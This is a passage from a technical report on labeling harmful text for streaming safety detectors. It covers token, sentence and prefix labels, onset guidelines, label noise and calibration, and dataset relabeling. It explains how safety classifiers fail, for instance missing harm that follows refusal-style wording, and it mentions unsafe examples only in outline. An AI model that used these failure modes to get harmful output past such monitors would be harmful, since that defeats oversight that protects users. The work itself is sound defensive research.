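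Token labels show which words are harmful. A gate that counts flagged tokens, like the one Li and colleagues built, can use them directly, but they don't match a present-risk score. In the fourth sentence, 17 of the 20 tokens are unmarked, so a detector trained on these labels should score most of the sentence as harmless, even though the prefix has been unsafe since the third sentence. A developer can solve this by treating everything from the first marked token onwards as unsafe, but the onset then depends on a single token, and one stray mark in the first sentence would move it more than 20 tokens earlier.

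Labels for isolated sentences have a similar problem. They would train a detector to treat the fourth sentence as harmless, even though it is harmless only when read without the third.

Prefix labels describe exactly the event that a present-risk score estimates, and the first unsafe prefix gives the onset. The last prefix is the complete response, so its label is also the response-level label. Prefix labels don't show where a harmful passage ends, so an application can't use them to delete only that passage. Here they also locate the onset only to within a 20-token sentence.

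### Harm that no single sentence contains

The main objection to token labels in *SingProbe Technical Report* is that harm often arises from a combination of words and from the surrounding context, so an isolated token has no stable label. Suppose a user asks how to get into a particular house without being seen, and the model replies that the owners leave at eight, that the back door doesn't lock, and that the neighbours are away until Sunday. Each statement is harmless alone, but together, in answer to this request, they help a burglar. A house-sitter might receive the same three statements as ordinary instructions.

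Warnings can mislead an annotator into marking harmless text as unsafe or harmful text as safe. Li and colleagues show a response from their dataset, FineHarm, that answers four requests. The model sorts some numbers, writes a poem about the ocean, gives steps for breaking into someone's email, and ends with a breakfast recipe. It condemns email hacking before giving the steps and notes afterwards that they are illegal. Both warnings are harmless on their own, but they don't make the steps safe. With sentence labels, the response becomes safe again at the recipe. With prefix labels, it stays unsafe to the end because the steps are still on the user's screen.

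Quotations are harder to label. A hateful slogan quoted in a history lesson may be unsafe on its own but safe after an introduction that identifies it as propaganda. But the model might quote the slogan first and explain it in the next sentence. An annotator who has read the whole response would probably call every prefix safe, while one who has only the first sentence, as the detector does at that point, might call it unsafe.

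Either approach can work if annotators apply it consistently. If they label with hindsight and 70% of responses that open with this slogan go on to explain it, the calibrated score after the first sentence is 0.3. If they judge only the text so far and label that opening unsafe, the response counts as unsafe whatever follows. Mixing the two approaches would produce responses labeled unsafe and then safe again, which contradicts the principle that later text can't remove unsafe content already written.

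### Toxic spans in short posts

Span labels for harmful text come largely from research on social media. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab and used a pilot round on Amazon Mechanical Turk to select 253 annotators from 621 candidates. Three annotators classified each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority choice became the label, except for 919 posts where all three chose differently. When the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three annotators highlighted the words that justified the decision. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, and posts in the dataset average 23 tokens.

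Mathew and colleagues averaged the annotators' highlights, so a word chosen by two of three annotators received a value of 0.67, and then rescaled the values within each post. This preserves information about disagreement that a vote on each word would discard. But the annotators were explaining their verdict on the whole post, not looking for the point at which it became hateful, so they could highlight the clearest insult and ignore a milder one that came earlier.

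*SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) was a competition to find toxic spans. Crowdworkers marked the spans in posts already labelled toxic, and the organisers scored entries by character-level F1, which ignores the order of the characters. If the true span is 20 characters long, a system that marks only the first ten and one that marks only the last ten both score 0.67, but a gate using the first system could stop ten characters earlier.

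Many toxic posts in this dataset have no marked span. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reports 528 such posts out of 8,629, and *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) reports 19.7% in the test set. The annotators either couldn't point to particular words or pointed to different ones, and both are likely when the toxicity lies in what the post says as a whole. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* also reports that annotators marked some harmless words and left some toxic ones unmarked. The average span is 2.29 words long, and the longest is 176.

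Researchers measure agreement between annotators with statistics that correct for chance agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. If annotators disagree on 22% of cases and would disagree on 50% by chance, alpha is 1 − 0.22/0.50, or 0.56. Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for two annotators. For both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

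| Dataset | Material | Agreement on the label | Agreement on spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | English posts | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain | Portuguese comments on politicians | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| TRuST | texts labeled for toxicity and its target | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| SemEval-2021 | English comments, all toxic | – | 0.55 or higher (kappa) |

The figures for HateXplain and HateBRXplain come from *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026). Mathew and colleagues had reported a slightly higher figure, 0.46, for HateXplain's labels but, according to *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, gave none for the spans. The TRuST figures come from *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), whose annotators had three rounds of training. Two experts labeled HateBRXplain, which may help explain why its agreement is the highest.

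In three of these datasets, annotators agreed on the spans about as well as they agreed on whether the text was toxic, or somewhat less well. This comparison favors spans. HateXplain's annotators highlighted words only after a majority had found the post offensive or hateful, which removed many doubtful cases. TRuST's measure gives partial credit for overlapping spans, and its annotators marked either individual words or the entire sentence. Annotators would also have many more places to disagree in a response of several hundred words.

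### How FineHarm labels words

Human span labels are too expensive for the tens of thousands of long responses used to train a detector, so Li and colleagues produced FineHarm's labels automatically in five steps.

1. They took 8,338 harmful and 29,564 benign responses from the WildGuard dataset. A model with its safety training removed wrote additional responses, and three moderation tools (Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service and LlamaGuard) voted on which were harmful. This raised the number of harmful responses to 14,064.
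2. A language model split each response into sentences and labeled every sentence harmful or harmless.
3. They dropped responses whose sentence labels contradicted the response label. A harmful response had to contain at least one harmful sentence, and a benign one had to contain none. About 29,000 responses remained.
4. A grammatical tagger found the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence. The method marks these content words as harmful and leaves the others, such as prepositions and conjunctions, unmarked.
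5. Each token received the label of the word it belongs to.

The labeling model reads the whole response in one pass, so it can use later sentences to interpret earlier ones, which a streaming detector can't do. The template includes the response but not the user's request, and without the request, the three facts about the house would probably look harmless. The model is also instructed to identify sentences that are "harmful or sensitive", a wider category than unsafe ones.

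That wide category may explain why the third step unexpectedly cut the number of benign responses by 45%, from 29,564 to 16,245, but the number of harmful ones by only 9%, from 14,064 to 12,837. If the consistency check accounts for the whole loss, the model labeled at least one sentence harmful in nearly half of the benign responses. Some of these responses may really have been harmful, but others probably just discussed a dangerous subject. Removing them all makes the labels more consistent but leaves fewer harmless answers on sensitive subjects, which are the ones a gate is most likely to stop by mistake.

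In the remaining harmful responses to harmful prompts, 46.0% of sentences and 32.8% of words are marked. The average response has 21 sentences and 416 words, so about ten sentences and 136 words are marked. Only 160 harmful responses came from harmless prompts, and their shares are slightly lower, at 40.0% of sentences and 27.1% of words.

Li and colleagues tried two other methods before choosing the grammatical rule. One compared how likely each token was under a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it, and marked tokens with a large difference. The other asked GPT-4o-mini to make the response harmless by deleting words, and marked the words it deleted. Li and colleagues inspected the results by hand and judged both methods unreliable.

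In principle, the deletion method can mark harmful words more precisely than the grammatical rule. Its instructions include a phrase about setting fire to vehicles, followed by a list of vehicle types. Deleting the two words that describe the act leaves a harmless list. If the phrase counts as a harmful sentence, the grammatical rule also marks every vehicle in the list, so "trucks" gets the same label as "fires".

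To compare the three methods, Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter detector on each set of labels. Its F1 scores on benign and harmful responses averaged 89.9% with the likelihood labels, 92.8% with the deletion labels and 97.9% with the grammatical labels. This test measures how well the detector classifies whole responses, so it gives little evidence about whether the right words were marked. The Sing Team later inspected FineHarm by hand and found substantial noise in the word labels.

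Li and colleagues also found that harmful words are spread roughly evenly across the responses, so a detector can't identify them by position. But a gate needs to find the first one. If 46% of the sentences in a 21-sentence response were harmful and scattered at random, the first harmful sentence would on average be the second or third. *SingProbe Technical Report* states that in existing datasets generally, most unsafe responses turn harmful near the beginning. A detector that only reacts to a dangerous request would then seem to find the onset quite well.

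### From words to sentences

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives low agreement between annotators as its reason for not using token labels to test detection delay. Its human annotators instead looked for the earliest sentence in which the response became unsafe or controversial. The Qwen Team dropped samples with inconsistent annotations, leaving 813 ordinary responses and 569 that also include the model's reasoning. (For training, it located onsets automatically, partly by sampling continuations of each prefix.)

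Dropping the inconsistent samples makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but also makes the test easier. Responses that become harmful gradually are likely to divide annotators, so they are probably underrepresented. The "controversial" category, which covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application, adds another complication. An operator who allows controversial content needs to know where the first unsafe sentence is, and it may come much later than the first controversial one.

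Yu and colleagues also label by sentence in StreamSafe, the dataset they built for SentGuard, but they label prefixes as safe, unsafe or uncertain. A prefix is safe if it is benign, refuses an unsafe request, or discusses a sensitive subject without giving practical help. It is unsafe once it has provided clear harmful assistance or otherwise broken the policy. It is uncertain if it contains signs of risk but not enough evidence for a confident unsafe label. Each annotation also records what the response is doing (such as refusing or giving a cautionary answer), its risk level (low, medium or high), and any of eight harm categories that apply.

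The medium risk level includes subjects on which "later content may become unsafe". This asks annotators to predict, whereas the definition of an unsafe prefix covers only what the model has already written. After the second sentence of the pesticide response, one annotator might choose "safe" because nothing harmful has appeared, and another might choose "uncertain" because the answer seems likely to become harmful. If the operator treats uncertain prefixes as unsafe, as Yu and colleagues do in their main streaming tests, the second annotator's label marks the onset one sentence too early.

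The dataset contains about 61,500 examples made from 8,900 full conversations. Yu and colleagues identify the earliest sentence with unsafe evidence, then choose prefixes around it. Before that point, they use the longest safe prefix and a random shorter one, if there is one. After it, they use up to three consecutive prefixes and the complete response. The pesticide response would produce four examples, ending at sentences one and two (safe) and three and five (unsafe). The examples ending at sentences two and three let the detector directly compare text just before and just after the onset.

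This procedure labels every chosen prefix safe or unsafe. The statistics from Yu and colleagues combine uncertain with unsafe examples, so it isn't clear how many prefixes are labeled uncertain. Yu and colleagues also don't allow a prefix to be labeled safe after an earlier one was labeled unsafe, unless someone corrects the earlier label. An annotator who marks a quoted slogan unsafe and then reaches its explanation therefore has to go back and change the label, which amounts to labeling with hindsight.

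StreamSafe's sentences are often shorter than real ones, because the software splits text at commas as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. This explains why the chunks in Yu and colleagues' speed test were so short. The software also splits at punctuation inside abbreviations, web addresses, code and decimal numbers, so 2.5 becomes two chunks. An unpunctuated list can become one very long chunk, or disappear if no punctuation follows it, because the software discards any text after the last punctuation mark.

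The Sing Team labels onsets in its test set, SingStreamBench, by extending the prefix one sentence at a time. Three language models first check the response-level label of each original example, and only examples with unanimous agreement are kept. For each unsafe response, one of the models, Kimi-K2.6, then classifies the first sentence as safe or unsafe. If it is safe, the model classifies the first two sentences together, then the first three, and so on until a prefix is unsafe. The onset is the start of that prefix's last sentence. For a safe response, the model must classify every prefix as safe.

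This method works well on the house example, where the first fact, and perhaps the second, would pass, and the onset would fall on the sentence that completes the useful combination. It also keeps the judge from using later text, so the judge has only the text a detector would have. The full set has 2,428 samples, some with harmless material placed before the unsafe part, and people verified a core set of 210.

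### Cost, agreement and precision

| Dataset | How it locates the harm | Size | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineHarm | a model labels sentences, a rule marks words | 29,000 responses | Li and colleagues compared methods by hand |
| Qwen3Guard's delay test | people choose the earliest sentence | 1,382 responses | people made every onset label |
| StreamSafe | prefixes around the earliest unsafe evidence | 61,500 full and partial conversations | Yu and colleagues inspected a subset |
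| SingStreamBench | a model judges growing prefixes | 2,428 responses | people verified a core set of 210 |

FineHarm's method takes the least compute, since the labeling model reads each response once. Extending the prefix takes three judgments for the pesticide response and 21 for a safe response of 21 sentences. Because the judge rereads the beginning each time, it reads 231 sentences in total for that safe response.

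Repeated judgments also make false alarms accumulate for the annotator, as they do for a gate. If the judge wrongly calls 2% of safe prefixes unsafe and its errors are independent, a response with ten safe prefixes has an 18% chance of receiving an onset that is too early. A developer could instead use binary search, testing the prefix that ends in the middle of the response and then moving earlier or later. This finds the onset among 21 sentences in about five judgments, but one wrong judgment can place it far from the true onset. Either method benefits from a second judge that checks the prefixes just before and just after the proposed onset.

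Researchers have published agreement figures for spans in short posts but very few for onsets in long responses. The usual statistics can also be hard to interpret. Suppose one annotator puts the onset in the pesticide response at token 41 and another puts it at token 61. If every token from the onset onward counts as unsafe, they agree on 80 of 100 tokens. The first annotator labels 60% of tokens unsafe and the second 40%, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.62.

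That is good agreement by the standards of toxic-span labeling, but the two annotators chose different sentences. A gate that stops at token 50 is nine tokens late by one annotator's label and 11 tokens early by the other's. In a longer response, the same gap could produce an even higher kappa. Developers would learn more from the share of responses in which two people choose the same sentence, the share in which their choices are at most one sentence apart, and the typical gap in tokens between their labels.

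Annotators agree more often on sentence labels, but these labels are less precise. If the onset sentence opens with eight harmless words, a detector that fires as soon as the meaning becomes clear will seem about ten tokens late, because the label marks the start of the sentence. This doesn't matter for a gate that holds each sentence until it passes a check, since that gate can't release half a sentence. For a gate that displays each token immediately, a developer can have people mark the first harmful phrase within the onset sentence, which is much less work than marking every harmful word in the response.

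### Rules for an onset guideline

Annotators can't agree on the onset if they have different events in mind. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request in eight sentences of 20 tokens each. It agrees to help in the first sentence, introduces the instructions with a heading in the second, names the materials in the fourth, and gives the first step that someone could follow in the fifth. The onset is token 1, 21, 61 or 81, depending on which of these events counts. A detector that stops the response at token 30 is late if the onset is token 1 or 21, and early if it is token 61 or 81.

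Datasets differ on where unsafe content starts. The example in FineHarm's labeling instructions marks a heading that announces steps for hurting someone as harmful, and a warning about legal consequences as harmless. The Qwen Team's policy for responses covers content that delivers harmful information or advice, so a promise to help would not count by itself. StreamSafe's definition of an unsafe prefix also requires actual assistance or another breach of the policy, but its medium risk level includes incomplete harmful intent. A detector trained on one of these datasets could therefore seem to flag content too early or too late on another, even if it had learned its training labels perfectly.

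A written guideline should settle at least the following points.

- Annotators should read the user's request as well as the response.
- The guideline has to state whether agreeing to help, or a heading that promises instructions, counts as unsafe. If neither does, the onset is the first detail that gives real help.
- It needs a separate test for each kind of harm. For dangerous instructions the test might be the first usable detail, but an insult or a threat is harmful as soon as the model writes it.
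- When several harmless facts become harmful together, the onset is the sentence that completes the combination, not the first fact.
- A warning doesn't start the unsafe part and doesn't cancel it. Harmless text after the onset doesn't make the prefix safe again.
- For quotations, fiction and false claims that the model goes on to correct, the guideline should state whether annotators may use later text. If they may, they should apply the same hindsight to every prefix.
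- Borderline content needs its own label, with a separate record of the first borderline sentence and the first clearly unsafe one, so that operators with different policies can use the same data.
- The guideline should define a sentence in lists, tables and code, and state whether the recorded position is the start of the onset sentence or its first harmful phrase.

The guideline also needs worked examples close to each boundary, such as a heading with nothing after it, or a description of a crime that names the method but leaves out the steps. Two people can test a draft by separately labeling the same 50 or so responses and sorting their disagreements by rule. If most of the disagreements involve headings, the rule on headings needs rewriting, but if they are scattered across the rules, the annotators probably need more training.

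## How wrong labels distort scores and stopping decisions

Some labels will be wrong even with a careful guideline. A detector trained on these labels learns to predict the labels annotators assign, which can differ from what the policy requires. A gate that treats the detector's scores as probabilities may then stop the response too early, too late or not at all.

### Where the errors come from

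Label noise means labels that differ from those a careful annotator would assign under the stated policy. An annotator can misjudge a whole response, or recognize that it is unsafe but mark the onset in the wrong sentence. Developers add more errors when they copy a response's label to every token in it.

Disagreement about policy is harder to classify. Two datasets can follow different policies, with every label correct under its own dataset's policy. Noise appears only when a developer merges the datasets or an operator uses the detector to enforce a third policy.

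| Source of error | Example | Likely effect on a present-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong response label | An annotator marks the whole pesticide response safe | too low on similar harmful text |
| Misplaced onset | An annotator puts the onset in sentence two | rises a sentence early |
| Copied label | A developer marks all five sentences unsafe | too high on harmless openings |
| Different policies | One dataset counts a promise to help as unsafe, another doesn't | in between, and right for neither policy |

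### Random flips squeeze the scores together

Suppose annotators mark safe responses unsafe with probability r0 and unsafe responses safe with probability r1, whatever the responses contain. Take a group of similar responses in which a share p is really unsafe. The annotators correctly mark p × (1 − r1) of the group unsafe and wrongly mark another (1 − p) × r0. A detector calibrated to their labels reports the sum, which simplifies to

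r0 + (1 − r0 − r1) × p.

With r0 = 0.1 and r1 = 0.2, the score is 0.1 + 0.7p, so it ranges from 0.1 for a response that is certainly safe to 0.8 for one that is certainly unsafe. A gate therefore stops every response at a threshold of 0.1 and none at 0.85. An operator who knows the two error rates can compensate by applying the same formula to the threshold, which changes 0.1 to 0.17 and 0.85 to 0.695.

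Low thresholds are very sensitive to r0, the fraction of safe responses wrongly labeled "unsafe". With a threshold of 0.01, one such error per 100 safe responses is enough to make the gate stop every response.

Detectors trained on noisy labels often still give scores close to 0 and 1 because they are overconfident. Their scores become less extreme when a developer calibrates them on noisy labels. If a detector correctly gives a group of responses a score of 0.99, but annotators wrongly marked a tenth of the group safe, the detector will look overconfident and temperature scaling will pull its scores towards 0.5. Some of the overconfidence that researchers have measured in safety detectors may therefore come from errors in the test labels.

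Flipped labels also interfere with the correction for how common unsafe responses are. Suppose half of the training responses are really unsafe, so that with these error rates 45% are labeled "unsafe", and 1% of live traffic is unsafe. A certainly unsafe response has a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Adjusting those odds from a 45% base rate to 1% gives a probability of about 0.05. Since no response can now score higher than that, the gate with a threshold of 0.1, which used to stop every response, stops none. The operator has to correct the scores for flipped labels first, which turns 0.8 back into 1, and then correct for the base rate.

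Noisy labels also carry less information, so a developer needs more of them to estimate a group's unsafe share with the same precision. At these error rates, the developer needs about twice as many labels as with perfect ones if the share is 0.5, and about 20 times as many if it is 0.01.

### A noisy test set hides the damage

If the same annotators label the test set, the squeezed scores look perfectly calibrated. Of the responses scored 0.8, 80% have an "unsafe" label, and of those scored 0.1, 10% do, so the expected calibration error is zero. A flawless detector would give 0 to every safe response and 1 to every unsafe one. On a test set with 500 of each, its calibration error against these labels would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 15%. A developer choosing between the two on calibration would therefore pick the detector with the squeezed scores over the flawless one.

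The flawless detector would look mediocre on other measures too. It flags all 500 unsafe responses, but only 400 of them are labeled "unsafe". It also passes 50 safe responses that are wrongly labeled "unsafe". Scored against these labels, its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.89 and its F1 is 0.84. Its false positive rate is 18%, because it flags 100 of the 550 responses labeled "safe".

Checking a random sample of test labels by hand reveals wrong labels. Checking only the cases where the detector and the label disagree takes less time, but it leaves every error they share uncorrected and makes the detector look better than it is.

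### Errors that follow the content

Random label flips keep responses in the right order as long as the flip rates r0 and r1 add up to less than 1, so an operator can correct for the flips by adjusting the scores with a formula or choosing a new threshold. These corrections stop working when annotators make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others.

Suppose annotators mark 40% of harmless chemistry answers unsafe and overlook 40% of veiled threats, but make no other errors. A detector that learns these labels gives a chemistry answer with a real risk of 0.1 a score of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.46. It gives a possible threat with a real risk of 0.5 a score of 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. The less dangerous text ranks higher, and temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't correct the order because they only rescale the score. The wrong order would also score better on a test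 set labeled by the same annotators.

Preference data can produce errors of this kind on a large scale. In a preference dataset, annotators choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had GPT-4o-mini judge the safety of each response separately in two well-known datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" means the safer of the two, but GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of chosen responses unsafe. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the rejected response is often just the less helpful one, and GPT-4o-mini judged 87.2% of rejected responses safe. In one pair, the rejected response is a refusal to give out a senator's home address.

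Kumar and colleagues' figures show what would happen to a detector if its developer read "chosen" as safe and "rejected" as unsafe, although they wanted data for training language models and PKU-SafeRLHF also has separate safety labels. The last column of the table applies the flip formula as if the errors were random.

| Dataset | Chosen but unsafe | Rejected but safe | r0 | r1 | Range of scores |
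|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 82.2% | 2.1% | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.11 to 0.54 |
| HH-RLHF | 6.6% | 87.2% | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.48 to 0.66 |

Label errors depend heavily on content. A moderately harmful response gets a "safe" label when paired with a worse response and an "unsafe" label when paired with a refusal, so its label is weak evidence of how harmful the response itself is.

Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs in which a judge had labeled the chosen response safe and the rejected one unsafe, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs, or 11.8%. On 200 other responses, half of which it had labeled safe, the judge agreed with human annotators 93% of the time. It labeled 13 unsafe responses safe and one safe response unsafe. If 13% of the "safe" labels in the filtered dataset were also wrong, about 1,400 of the chosen responses would be unsafe.

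### Onsets in the wrong place

A misplaced onset affects only the text around the boundary, so it can change when a gate stops the response without changing how well the detector separates complete responses. Suppose annotators choose the right onset sentence 70% of the time, the sentence before it 20% of the time and the sentence after it 10% of the time. A detector that fits these labels scores the last safe sentence at up to 0.2, the onset sentence at 0.9 and the next sentence at 1.

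Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.9 stops these responses in the right place. A threshold of 0.95 stops them a sentence late, and a threshold of 0.1 can stop them a sentence early, depending on what else is in the training data. If half of all similar sentences come from responses that stay safe, the score before the onset falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Labels that are too early therefore matter most to operators who use low thresholds.

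There is little evidence on real onset labels. The Sing Team gives no error rate for the noisy word labels it found in FineHarm. In its tests of nine detector configurations, token-level AUC ranged from 0.868 to 0.960 on SingStreamBench's manually verified core set but only from 0.946 to 0.957 on FineHarm. Wrong labels could explain the narrower range on FineHarm, since they lower every detector's score and limit the best detector's lead. The range could also be narrow because most onsets in existing datasets come early and are easy to find.

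### Copying one label to every token

Response-level labels are much more common than onset labels, so developers often train streaming detectors by copying each response's label to all of its tokens, including the harmless ones before an onset.

Suppose 100 training responses share the same harmless opening and 40 of them end unsafely. If each opening takes the label of its full response, 40 copies are labeled "unsafe" and 60 "safe", so a detector calibrated to those labels gives the opening a score of 0.4. That score is wrong as a measure of present risk, because the opening contains nothing unsafe and should score 0. A gate with a threshold of 0.1 would stop all 100 responses at the opening, and 60 of those stops would be false and 40 premature.

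A score of 0.4 is a correct forecast for these training responses, but it may be wrong for others, because a forecast depends on the base rate of unsafe responses and on the model that writes the response. If the opening is equally common in safe and unsafe responses and 1% of traffic is unsafe, the forecast should be 0.01. A developer who wants forecasts can use copied labels, but only on responses that resemble the ones the detector will see.

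Because these mistakes occur only before the onset, the flip formula, which assumes random mistakes, doesn't apply to the dataset as a whole, and a detector can still learn to judge complete responses well. One Sing Team probe, trained with copied labels and equal weight on every token, reached an AUC of 0.974 for whole responses but 0.923 for tokens. A loss that gives more weight to tokens the probe scores as risky raised these figures to 0.989 and 0.948.

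Copying a label from a conversation to a response causes a similar error. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had people label whole conversations for the NVIDIA dataset in *AEGIS2.0*. Each conversation was either a prompt alone or a prompt with a response. If a user asks for something dangerous and the model refuses, the conversation is unsafe even though the response is safe. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had three language models vote on the response whenever people had marked the conversation unsafe.

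Ghosh and colleagues also trained a detector without this step, so that each response inherited the label of its conversation. Its F1 on responses fell from 0.753 to 0.511 on WildGuardTest and from 0.789 to 0.521 on XSTest, while its results on prompts changed by less than three points. The gap on WildGuardTest may be partly due to the choice of the three models and their instructions. Ghosh and colleagues chose them by how closely their verdicts matched those of WildGuard, a detector from the same project as the test.

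### Correct labels that teach the wrong lesson

A dataset can mislead a detector even if every label is right. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted how often responses to harmful prompts in two safety-detector training datasets contained a refusal.

| Dataset | Responses to harmful prompts | Refusals | Refusals labeled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 21,286 | 10,651 | 0 |
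| GR-Train | 43,074 | 19,750 | 114 |

Refusals are usually safe, so these labels may well be correct. The imbalance probably arises because developers commonly collect safe responses from models that refuse harmful requests and unsafe ones from models without safety training, which rarely refuse. A detector can then do well on this data by recognising the wording of a refusal, without detecting harm in the rest of the response. Such a detector could miss the harm in a response like the one in FineHarm that condemns email hacking and then explains how to do it.

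Feng and colleagues repaired seven detectors without retraining them. They used examples where refusal wording had changed a detector's verdict to find the parts of its network responsible, then permanently switched those parts off. This removed 0.7% to 8.6% of the components they considered, depending on the detector. Before the repair, refusal wording caused the detectors to miss an average of 16.4% of harmful responses on WildGuardTest and 20.4% on the AEGIS2.0 test set. Afterward, these averages fell to 3.4% and 4.1%.

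Average F1 on unmodified responses fell by 0.3 points on WildGuardTest and rose by 2.5 points on the other set. The detectors remained good at recognising real refusals, but the repair made some of them more likely to flag harmful and harmless responses alike. For the smallest Llama Guard 3, recall on WildGuardTest rose from 0.64 to 0.77 while F1 fell slightly, which implies precision dropped from about 0.70 to 0.56. An operator would have to choose a new threshold after a repair like this.

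Better training data might avoid the problem. Ghosh and colleagues added 5,200 synthetic responses that refuse in various ways, such as explaining the danger or offering a safer alternative. Feng and colleagues found that two detectors trained on data from this project relied much less on refusal wording, though the detectors also differ in other ways. Adding the refusals raised response F1 from 0.847 to 0.883 on XSTest but lowered it from 0.771 to 0.757 on WildGuardTest. More varied refusals still don't provide examples of responses that contain both a refusal and harmful content. For a streaming detector, developers would need onset labels on such responses that mark the refusal as safe and only the later text as unsafe.

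### Voting and second opinions

The simplest remedy for random errors is to ask several annotators and take the majority label. If three annotators are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. With five annotators, this falls to 5.8%. If all of them make the same mistakes, voting does not reduce the error rate.

Ghosh and colleagues collected at least three human labels per conversation and report about 74% agreement. If that figure is how often two annotators made the same choice between safe and unsafe, and their errors were independent, then each annotator was wrong about 15% of the time and a majority vote of three would be wrong about 6% of the time. If annotators misunderstood the policy in the same way, the real error rate would be higher, but agreement would not be lower.

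Having language models vote on labels is cheaper than using human annotators, but models from the same family probably share many mistakes. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes combining the verdicts of several Qwen models, using a small set of human labels as a reference. The combined labels had an F1 above 0.9 on human-labeled validation data. That is good for a classifier, but an F1 of 0.9 is consistent with error rates of 10% in each direction if the two classes are equally common. A detector calibrated to labels with those error rates would never give a score below 0.1.

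Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, use repeated votes to correct existing labels. They collected 1.9 million examples from public sources and had a language model, GLM-5.1, relabel each one. They kept the examples whose new label matched the original. For the rest, the model labeled the text three more times. If all three votes supported the same change, a human expert decided whether to accept it, and if the votes were split, the example became "borderline". The process and its quality filters kept 58% of the examples.

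With this method, no person reviews an example if the original label and the model share an error. If the expert rejects the model's correction, the method discards the example, although the original label was probably right. The model consistently gets these discarded examples wrong, and a detector would benefit most from training on them. The comparisons in *DT-Guard* vary the reasoning and training stages but not the relabeling, so they don't show how much the cleaner labels helped.

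The Sing Team also drops a training example when its labeling models disagree on whether the example is safe, so the detector trains on less borderline text.

### Checking each half of the data with the other

A detector can memorise wrong labels in its training data and then repeat them, so it can't reliably check those labels. The Qwen Team avoided this by splitting the data in two and using models trained on one half to relabel the other. If a label in one half is wrong by chance, a model trained on the other half hasn't been trained on that label and will probably predict a different one. Systematic errors remain because both halves contain them. For example, models trained on either half of WildGuardMix would learn the same link between refusals and safety.

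The Qwen Team used this method twice, first to create its "controversial" label. The team had noticed that doubling the share of safe training examples made a detector more permissive. It therefore trained a strict model and a permissive one on each half of the data, using different shares of safe examples, and applied both to the other half. It labeled text "controversial" when the two models disagreed.

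The base-rate formula shows roughly which text gets the "controversial" label. Suppose the strict model doubles the odds that a text is unsafe, the permissive model halves them, and both use a threshold of 0.5. The strict model then flags text with an original score of at least 1/3, and the permissive model flags text with an original score of at least 2/3, so text between those scores is labeled controversial. That range includes both text on which policies differ and text that is hard for the models to classify. The label therefore measures the models' uncertainty, and only indirectly measures disagreement between people.

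An operator can count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table shows average F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on seven prompt datasets and seven response datasets.

| | No controversial label | Strict mode | Loose mode | Better mode for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 | 89.4 |
| Responses | 82.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 83.4 |

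On prompts, neither mode beats the ordinary detector when used on every dataset, but matching the mode to each dataset's policy does. Loose mode raised F1 from 70.2 to 80.2 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which has permissive rules, while strict mode raised it from 86.1 to 90.9 on the stricter Aegis dataset. To get the same gain, an operator must know which policy applies, which is usually easier for an operator enforcing one policy than for a developer merging many datasets. On responses, which matter more for a streaming gate, the policies seem to differ less and the gain is only about one point.

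The second time, the Qwen Team used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a teacher to correct the remaining labels, again relabeling each half with models trained on the other. This label distillation improved average F1 on prompts by 0.47 points in strict mode and 1.10 in loose mode, and on responses by 0.50 and 0.76. The largest improvement on any dataset was 3.3 points, while F1 fell by 1.3 on one response dataset. The Qwen Team attributes the gains to removing noisy labels. F1 at a fixed threshold could miss much of the benefit, because random label flips distort the scores themselves more than their order. Measuring calibration on carefully checked labels would be a better test.

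### Soft labels and corrected losses

A soft label is the share of annotators who called a response unsafe, much like the averaged highlights in HateXplain. With label q and score s, the log loss is

−q × ln s − (1 − q) × ln(1 − s),

which is lowest when s equals q. The detector therefore learns to predict this share, which may be just what the operator wants if annotators disagree because the policy leaves room for judgment. If they disagree because some of them are careless, the soft labels squeeze the scores in the same way as random flips. Three careless annotators who wrongly flag 10% of safe text give it an average label of 0.1, while a majority vote would give it about 0.03.

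During training, a noise-corrected loss applies the flip formula to the detector's predicted probability p before comparing it with the noisy label. With r0 = 0.1 and r1 = 0.2, the loss uses 0.1 + 0.7p in place of p. If 80% of the examples in a group are labeled "unsafe", the loss is lowest at p = 1, so the detector can learn the true probability from the noisy labels. After training, the developer uses p itself as the score.

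The correction depends on accurate estimates of the two error rates. To estimate them, a developer can have experts relabel a random sample and count how many safe responses were originally labeled "unsafe" and how many unsafe ones were labeled "safe". If the real r1 is 0.3 but the developer assumes 0.2, a certainly unsafe response gets a corrected score of (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.7, or 0.86, instead of 1. Overestimating r0 is more dangerous for a gate with a low threshold. If the real r0 is 0.05 but the developer assumes 0.1, a group with a real risk of 6% gets a corrected score of almost 0.

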